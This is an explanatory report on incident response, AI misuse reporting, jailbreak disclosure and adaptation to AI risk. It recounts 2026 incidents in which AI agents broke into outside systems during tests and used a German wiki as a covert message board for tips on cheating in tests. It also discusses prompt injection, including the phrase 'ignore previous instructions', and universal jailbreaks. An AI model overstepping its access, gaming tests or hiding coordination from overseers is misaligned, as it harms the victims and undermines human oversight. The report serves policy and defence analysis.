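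The head start can also end earlier. An attacker may steal a partner's access or get past the safeguards on a public model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public only two months after Glasswing began. A patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, and a weaker model may then be able to exploit a flaw it could not have found itself.

Defenders have to find, confirm and repair a flaw, then install the patch, before their head start ends. PHP's repair took ten weeks, and organisations need about 55 days to install half of the patches for exploited flaws, a total of just over four months. A four-month head start would leave no time to find and confirm the flaw, and a seven-month one would leave just under three months. Even then, half of the machines would still be vulnerable when the head start ended.

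Reviewing every finding by hand is too slow for that schedule. Anthropic's first 6,000 reviews took six months, and at the same pace the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. By then, several stronger models would have produced more findings. Defenders can make better use of a short head start by concentrating on internet-facing software that updates automatically, where a fix can reach most users before attackers catch up. If software doesn't update automatically, they may do more good by replacing it or taking it offline.

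## Who responds to attacks, and is there an equivalent for AI misuse?

The network of teams that respond to attacks on computers began in response to a worm in 1988 and now includes thousands of people. Only parts of such a system exist for AI misuse. AI companies run most of those parts, and the law often lets them decide whether to tell anyone about the misuse they find.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at MIT. It entered Unix machines by using a debugging feature in their mail program, by exploiting a buffer overflow in a program that looked up users, and by guessing passwords. On each machine, it checked whether a copy was already running. Administrators could have kept the worm out by faking a "yes", so Morris made it ignore the answer one time in seven. Extra copies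 built up on machines that the worm reached repeatedly, and many slowed to a halt. A machine reached 70 times would be running about ten extra copies.

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. According to Paul Graham, a friend of Morris who later wrote the spam filter, somebody got that number by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. Nobody made a full count, but Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking a hacker, surveyed the network and found about 2,000 infected machines in the first fifteen hours.

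Programmers at Berkeley had the first countermeasures ready within about twelve hours, and teams there and at MIT analyzed the worm to find out what else it did. Getting the fixes to people was harder. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning that night with steps to stop the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was too late to help. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes, so their administrators had to rely on knowing a colleague's telephone number.

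Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency paid for a permanent team at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, with a telephone line staffed day and night. The programmers who responded in 1988 had found the fix quickly without such a team, but they had lacked an agreed place to send information and a way to know whose advice to trust.

### From one team to hundreds

A second worm hit a network used by NASA in October 1989 and showed that several response teams could hinder one another. In 1990 they formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 800 members in over 100 countries. Many are national teams, and EU law has required every member state to have one since 2016.

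Industries set up their own groups to share information about attacks. American banks formed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) in 1999, after a 1998 presidential directive encouraged such groups, and electricity companies, hospitals and others followed. A bank that receives a new kind of fraudulent message can tell the other members what to look for.

Non-profits do much of the daily work. Spamhaus, founded in 1998, publishes blocklists that mail providers use. Shadowserver, which volunteers started in 2004, scans the internet for vulnerable machines, runs sinkholes and sends free daily reports to network owners and about 200 national teams. It nearly lost its data centre in 2020, when its main sponsor, Cisco, withdrew. Informal coalitions such as the Conficker Working Group form when one organisation can't handle a threat alone.

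Reporting was voluntary at first, but governments have gradually made some of it compulsory. The EU's NIS2 directive gives important companies 24 hours to send an early warning of a serious incident, 72 hours for a fuller notification and a month for a final report. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are using, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026, *Certifying Ghosts*). American listed companies have four working days to disclose an incident once they judge it material. A 2022 American law set limits of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents at critical infrastructure and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rules needed to enforce it.

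### Why companies share, and why they hold back

A company that reports an attack may be embarrassed by it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Sharing groups reduce the embarrassment by keeping membership small and letting members get to know one another. They also label each message under the Traffic Light Protocol, where red means only the people addressed may see it and clear means anyone may. Common data formats let one company's firewall use another's warning without anyone retyping it.

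Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. In 2006 an American court ordered Spamhaus, which had not defended itself, to pay $11.7 million to a bulk emailer on its blocklist. An appeals court cut the award to three dollars five years later, but few volunteers could endure such a judgment for that long. A 2015 American law protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack, and from competition law when they share them with rivals. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

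Companies also complain that governments collect information and return little. CISA runs a free service that passes warnings automatically between agencies and companies, but the number of warnings fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the inspector general of its parent department. One reason was that an agency that had supplied much of the data stopped sharing it.

Evidence on whether shared data arrives in time is mixed. In 2020 Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two expensive commercial feeds of attackers' addresses and files. For the 22 attacker groups that both feeds covered, 2.5% to 4% of the entries overlapped, and a shared entry reached the second feed about a month after the first, on average. Warnings sent directly to the owners of vulnerable machines have worked better. Three weeks after the Heartbleed flaw became public, researchers emailed the operators of some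 systems that were still exposed, and 39.5% of those contacted then patched, compared with 26.8% of a comparison group.

Sharing information about an attack can help only the targets the attacker has not yet reached. Suppose a gang attacks 30 banks, one a day, and the first bank notices after 11 days and warns the rest at once. The warning can protect 19 of them. If the gang uses AI agents to attack all 30 in one afternoon, the warning comes too late to protect any of them.

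### What exists for AI

AI companies' own threat reports are the most visible source of information about AI misuse. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, on average almost three months apart. Defenders can learn about new methods from reports published at that interval, but the reports come far too slowly to be used for blocking an attacker's current addresses.

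AI companies exchange warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers threats, worrying capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In testimony to Congress, its director named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not members. Of the four companies whose models the CLOSEDQUORUM malware queried, only Google is a member.

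In its May 2026 issue brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and warns against building one mechanism for all three (Frontier Model Forum (2026)). A company will tell rivals about a new jailbreak more readily if the same message does not go to a regulator, but a regulator needs to hear about failures that the company would prefer not to disclose.

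Britain's AI Security Institute and similar government bodies don't run an emergency line for victims. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect incidents after the fact, largely from the press, and have no identifier as dependable as a CVE number. One 2026 event, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, has two entries in the OECD's monitor, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the event's start to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024.

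| Task | Attacks on computers | AI misuse and runaway agents |
|---|---|---|
| Take reports from anyone | CERT/CC and national teams | Each AI company separately |
| Give each case a common name | CVE, for flaws | Overlapping databases |
| Exchange warnings among rivals | ISACs, FIRST | Frontier Model Forum, six members |
| Warn victims | National teams, Shadowserver | The AI company, if it can identify them |
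| Compel reports | NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act, US rules | EU AI Act, a few US states |
| Coordinate the repair | National teams, ad hoc coalitions | No standing body |

National incident response teams can still handle part of AI misuse. If an AI agent hacks a hospital, the hospital can call its national team like any other victim, and the team can help remove the intruder. But the team can't search an AI company's records to find out what else the attacker did with the model. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic had to find and notify the victims itself. If a response team finds a stolen API key on a victim's server at night, it needs someone at the AI company who can, before morning, cancel the key and look up how it was used.

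### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, some AI companies' own agents got into other organisations' systems. These incidents were malfunctions rather than misuse, but they tested whether the companies would notice an intrusion by their own models and whom they would tell.

OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. KQED reports that OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests days later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, saying that its security team had also noticed unusual activity internally. It later notified the owners of other services on which the agents had used exposed passwords.

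That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest break-ins dated from April, and neither of the first two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Another company's disclosure led Anthropic to find in two days what it had missed for about three months, which is a strong practical argument for reporting such failures.

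OpenAI was less open about the German wiki. Its agents had used the site since spring as a message board for tips on cheating in tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. Independent researchers published the story on 4 September. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI replied that it considered the case similar to others it had disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). On 16 September the company published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour.

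The lack of a standard is only part of the explanation. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer. Yet the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). The obvious difference is that the Commission is backed by a law. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only when the story was about to come out.

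Outsiders have also had trouble checking the companies' accounts. OpenAI let researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face incident, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that such groups depend on the companies' goodwill for future access. Victims of ordinary hacking also choose their investigators and limit what they may publish, but in this case the company under investigation was the source of the attack.

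### Why Europe asked and California did not

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail about the break-ins and whether any had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

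The Commission's case is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and the companies were testing the agents internally. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk properly. If the exemption applies, Europe's reporting duty would not cover the stage at which companies run their strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

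California has a reporting law too, but an official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach may have met some of these conditions, but it did not clearly meet all of them.

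Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer without the information the report is supposed to supply. They would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt. A company could send a short notice first and the details later, much as European companies already do under NIS2. The same high thresholds exclude most misuse. The espionage campaign of 2025 caused no known deaths and no damage near $1 billion, so a company that discovered a similar one today would probably not have to report it to these states.

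California has copied one useful part of the older system, its confidentiality. Developers can file reports confidentially with the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts these reports from public records requests. That should make a lower threshold easier to accept. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen the law. Bengio and colleagues observed in February that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary.

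### Can people respond fast enough?

Intruders have become much faster than the people trying to detect them. In 2024, the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated had lasted 11 days before the victim learned of it, and 57% of victims were told by an outsider. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another in 2024, and 29 minutes in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Mandiant found that intruders who pass their access to a second gang now do so within 22 seconds of breaking in, compared with more than eight hours in 2022.

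These figures come from different sets of victims, and a long intrusion may do little damage until its last day. Still, by the time a team starts work the next morning, the intruder has usually moved beyond the first machine.

AI agents also leave responders more activity to review. The agents in the Hugging Face incident took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Reviewing them at one minute each would take a person more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the incident, but the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*). OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its programme for vetted defenders. Response teams need that kind of access before an emergency, because they won't have time to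 apply during one.

Automatic response can be much faster. Microsoft says its tools interrupt a ransomware attack in three minutes on average. In a 2025 survey by IBM, organisations that used AI and automation extensively found and contained breaches 80 days sooner than those that used none, though they probably had better security teams too. A small independent example comes from one of Anthropic's incidents, in which its model published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. The registry's systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 machines had already run it.

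It is hard to decide what a program may shut down by itself. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops and 20 vital servers, and a tool wrongly isolates each machine once every ten years. About three employees a day lose their connection for an hour, a small disruption compared with the benefit of stopping an intruder within minutes. There are only two false alarms a year on the servers, but if each outage costs $200,000, the company loses $400,000. It would be sensible to let the tool isolate laptops and have a person on call decide about servers. Attackers can exploit either choice, by targeting the servers or by setting off false alarms so that the company disconnects its own machines.

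An incident report mostly protects the next victims, so the value of a legal reporting deadline depends on how fast the attack spreads. If an AI-driven worm doubled every three days, as Anthropic's estimate would allow, it would grow by about a quarter in the 24 hours before a European early warning was due, and 32-fold in the 15 days California allows for an incident report. A worm as fast as Slammer would finish spreading before anyone started a report.

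Mayoral-Vilches predicts that even the Cyber Resilience Act's schedule may be too slow for attacks at machine speed. He also points out that the Act requires reports only once a maker has reliable evidence of exploitation, a threshold that may become meaningless if AI agents probe every product all the time. He works for a company that develops AI security agents, and he proposes using such agents for continuous defence. But his worry about evidence is sound, since reports about constant background attacks would bury the few that require action.

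### Fewer people to call

The United States has been losing responders while attacks accelerate. CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 in January 2025 to about 2,400 that December, through dismissals, buyouts and transfers. The administration proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by $495 million, about a sixth. CISA also stopped funding the information-sharing group for state and local governments, and the group now charges its members.

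Such cuts can weaken one of the agency's most useful services, its early warnings about ransomware. Researchers and companies often see signs that a ransomware gang has entered a network before the gang locks any files. CISA passed on more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023, some to schools and hospitals that then removed the intruder in time. The official who had led this work left in December 2025. Software can spot the intrusion, but someone still has to work out who owns the network, find a person there who will answer, and convince them that the call is not a fraud.

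## Which AI dangers cannot be patched like software?

Weaknesses in AI models and harm that happens outside computers are both hard to patch. A company can block a particular jailbreak, but similar prompts may still work. When the harm happens outside computers, there may be nothing to update, since a software update can't restore a victim's savings or make people immune to a new disease.

### Why blocking one jailbreak leaves others

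Some software flaws can be fixed completely. Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own and read every customer's record. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This works whatever the visitor types, even if no attacker has tried it before.

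A language model has no such separation, and the Morris II worm exploited this weakness. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it, because a model predicts what comes next from all the text it has received. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. He advises limiting the damage instead, for example by giving a model that reads strangers' email no more power than a stranger would have.

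Jailbreaks are hard to fix for a similar reason. Developers train a model on examples of refusals, and it learns to refuse requests that resemble them. A request in code or in a rare language may be too different to trigger a refusal. No single one of the model's billions of numbers causes this failure. If the developer adds that request to the training examples, the model will refuse it and some of its variants, but nobody can tell exactly which variants without trying them.

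OpenAI has made both kinds of repair. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers repeatedly examined the company's safeguards against biological misuse and found more than a dozen weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its classifiers.

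Repeated work of this kind does help. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that universal jailbreaks were taking longer to find, although the AI Security Institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant.

### One jailbreak, several companies

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models can share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search automatically for strings of characters that got past the models' safeguards. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the team could not see.

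*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The difference between the models suggests companies can do a lot to protect themselves.

The Log4j flaw affected many companies at once, but they could all install the same repaired component. If one jailbreak works on four companies' models, each company has to adjust its own model or classifiers and check that the change doesn't block too many innocent requests.

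A company that hosts its model can at least make the change for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Users normally install software patches to protect themselves, but an attacker has no such reason to install a patch that protects other people from misuse.

### Reporting a flaw that is not a bug

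Disclosure works best when everyone can agree that something is broken, as when a stranger can run code on a server. But people expect AI models to make some mistakes, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Telling a mail provider that its filter missed one spam message is hardly useful, but a reliable way to evade the filter is worth reporting. Fixing a model may also mean retraining it or changing its purpose. Outsiders often can't reproduce the problem because the company has replaced the version they tested.

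The proposal defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would describe the purpose and limits in more detail than they do now, automated tests would check each reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A developer could try to avoid complaints by describing the purpose very narrowly, so the scope could grow to include common uses the developer did not foresee.

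Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 for a similarly broad definition of a flaw. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then looked at where to report one. They compared 12 reporting systems, only three of which accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. They also found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

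The free tool FLARE-AI lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing evidence of such material can be a crime, the tool directs those cases to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Several organisations have committed to connecting to FLARE-AI, but nobody has yet measured whether it speeds up repairs.

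The CVE catalogue has not given jailbreaks common names as it has for software flaws. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy for assigning CVE numbers and directs people to other channels. It also generally gives no number to flaws on its own servers. This makes some sense, because people mainly use a CVE entry to learn what to fix, and a ChatGPT user has nothing to install. But without a common name, two companies may not realise they are dealing with the same jailbreak. MITRE created CVE because of the same confusion over software flaws.

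### What companies have adopted

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account shows how differently companies treated outside reports in August 2026.

| Company | What an outsider with a jailbreak could do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking: report through an open, unpaid programme. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: apply to join a confidential bounty programme |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: apply to join a confidential bounty programme |
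| Google DeepMind | Use feedback and legal complaint forms; jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Write to an email address; jailbreaks excluded from its bounty programme |
| Meta | No disclosure programme that covers jailbreaks |

Smaller companies often had even less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

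AI companies that provide an email address for reporting problems do not always answer the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

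Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that the confidential programmes bar researchers from publishing without the company's consent, even after a fix. It is also unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is reasonable, since nobody can withdraw a weapon recipe once it is public, but permanent secrecy also hides how often safeguards fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, warn every affected company and allow publication after a limited embargo. Both look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms, but their proposal closely resembles what CERT/CC already does for software.

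The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the US restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic then worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the method.

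Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4j flaw. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is useful for deciding what to fix first, but a jailbreak's score can fall because freely available tools can now do the same thing, even if nobody has fixed the jailbreak.

### Learning from failures

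Internet security improved under favorable conditions. Defenders could learn from many small failures, send one fix to millions of machines and accept some losses in the meantime. These conditions hold to very different degrees for other harms.

Defenders against fraud have many failures to learn from. A large bank sees so many cases that it can change a rule and find out within weeks whether losses fall. Fraud across society is harder to measure because many victims never report it, and Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common AI-assisted fraud is.

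Attacks on infrastructure are much rarer. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers elsewhere could study the attack, but their grids may use different equipment. Exercises can provide some of the missing experience.

Biological attacks have been very rare, and the next one might teach defenders little about AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company may keep only the conversations that its safeguards flagged as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. If the attacker used an open-weight model, no company would have a record.

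The damage done while defenders learn also differs. If they need 20 incidents to learn how to stop an attack, and each costs $1 million, the total is $20 million. If each costs about $10 billion, as the NotPetya worm did, the total is $200 billion. If the incidents were pandemics, nobody could accept going through 20 of them to learn how to prevent more.

### Sending out a fix

Banks can add a warning or a delay to all large transfers within a day, even though they can't update their customers' judgement. Adding these safeguards is close to patching software, although fraudsters can respond by asking for payment in another form.

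Infrastructure needs physical repairs as well as software patches. A damaged power transformer can take a year or more to replace. Ukraine's grid operators restored power within hours in 2015 because staff could still go to the substations and work the switches by hand. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) recommends preparing for such failures with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

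The closest equivalent to a patch for a new disease is a vaccine. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a first vaccine against it that December, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and people had to agree to take them. Masks and clean indoor air can help before anyone has identified the pathogen, much as a firewall protects a computer against unknown flaws.

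Defenders can also intervene before an attack. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA from a company, which can check the order against known dangerous sequences. This is a choke point, like the banks that handled payments for goods advertised by spam. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers issued patches, but the patched versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Screening also fails if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't check.

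### Accepting some losses

A bank can treat some fraud as a cost of business, although a single case can ruin the victim. A city can cope with a few hours without power, but several weeks without power or clean water could kill many people.

A mail filter that misses one harmful message in 50 may still be useful, but missing one attempt in 50 to start a pandemic could be disastrous. Suppose one group per decade tries to start a pandemic and has a 2% chance of success. If AI enables 20 groups to try, each with the same chance, the risk of a pandemic over the decade rises from 2% to 33%. To bring the risk back to 2%, defences would have to cut each group's chance of success to about 0.1%.

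### The case for adapting

Bernardi and colleagues compare AI policy with climate policy, which tries both to limit warming and to prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. They want more preparation because the cost of developing a given AI ability falls quickly. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered similar performance for a tenth of the price. Rules on who may build such a model would eventually have to cover a huge number of small developers.

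Bernardi and colleagues cite road deaths and smoking in Britain as dangers that society learned to reduce. But effective action against smoking came decades after people understood the harm. They acknowledge that AI may advance too fast for society to adjust in this way, and that some damage may be irreversible. They present adaptation as a supplement to controls on AI.

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, focuses on how long governments can contain a dangerous capability by watching the few companies able to build the most advanced models. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen is among the most advanced only at first, and a couple of years later a similar one may run on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world where atomic bombs need less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

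Toner calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses and help infrastructure companies prepare. But this depends on having enough time and using it well, and Toner warns that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly. In hacking, open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than a year, which is long enough to repair some important programs but too short to build a vaccine industry. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested.

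In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for placing defences where the harm occurs. Limits on access to AI can fail after one leak or the discovery of a cheaper training method, whereas spam filters, secure browsers and checks on DNA orders can still work whichever model an attacker uses. They also object to restricting innocent companies and users to prevent others from misusing the same technology.

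Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses internet worms as a precedent because defenders contained them without restricting access to computers. For years, anyone could also freely get tools that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders made those tools part of routine testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these changes were painful and that the US government has invested too little in resilience.

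They are right that existing defences against bioterrorism also help against terrorists who use AI, but that doesn't mean those defences are strong enough for many more attackers. They also acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for companies to adopt new technology, so the slow adoption they expect to soften AI's effect on jobs would offer little protection here.

### The case against relying on it

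The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the 2026 essay responds, argues that older technologies are a poor guide to AI because its abilities can surprise even its developers. He thinks this can justify blocking the release of dangerous products. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. But its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is that unusual.

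The most serious objection is that society can't learn by trial and error if a single failure could kill millions of people. This argument is persuasive about the scale of the harm, but how likely AI makes that harm is less certain. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a novice could succeed. In 2023, according to TIME, the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took test tubes of pandemic ingredients to a White House briefing and said a chatbot had given him the recipe. He was an experienced scientist, so his demonstration was better evidence that AI could supply the information than that a beginner could do the laboratory work.

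Even if the danger is real, delaying new releases may not prevent it, because a delay does nothing about open-weight models already in circulation.

Other critics distrust the historical record. *AI and cheap weapons* suggests that humanity has avoided more world-ending weapons mainly because it has not discovered them, only partly because it chose not to build them. Only civilisations that survived can look back on how they adapted, which makes survival look easier than it was. Internet security also had some luck, such as WannaCry's accidental kill switch.

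This bias is strongest for disasters that leave nobody to record them. People survived to write about the 1918 influenza and Covid-19, so we can still learn from history about pandemics of that size. The bias makes past survival weaker evidence of safety, but we can't infer from it how likely a worse disaster is.

The two sides disagree more about what to do when a dangerous model is ready before the defences are than about preparation. Toner supports limited delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Delay also has drawbacks, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. The case for delay is much stronger for a model that could help someone start a pandemic than for one that mainly helps with fraud, because banks can still improve their defences after the first losses.
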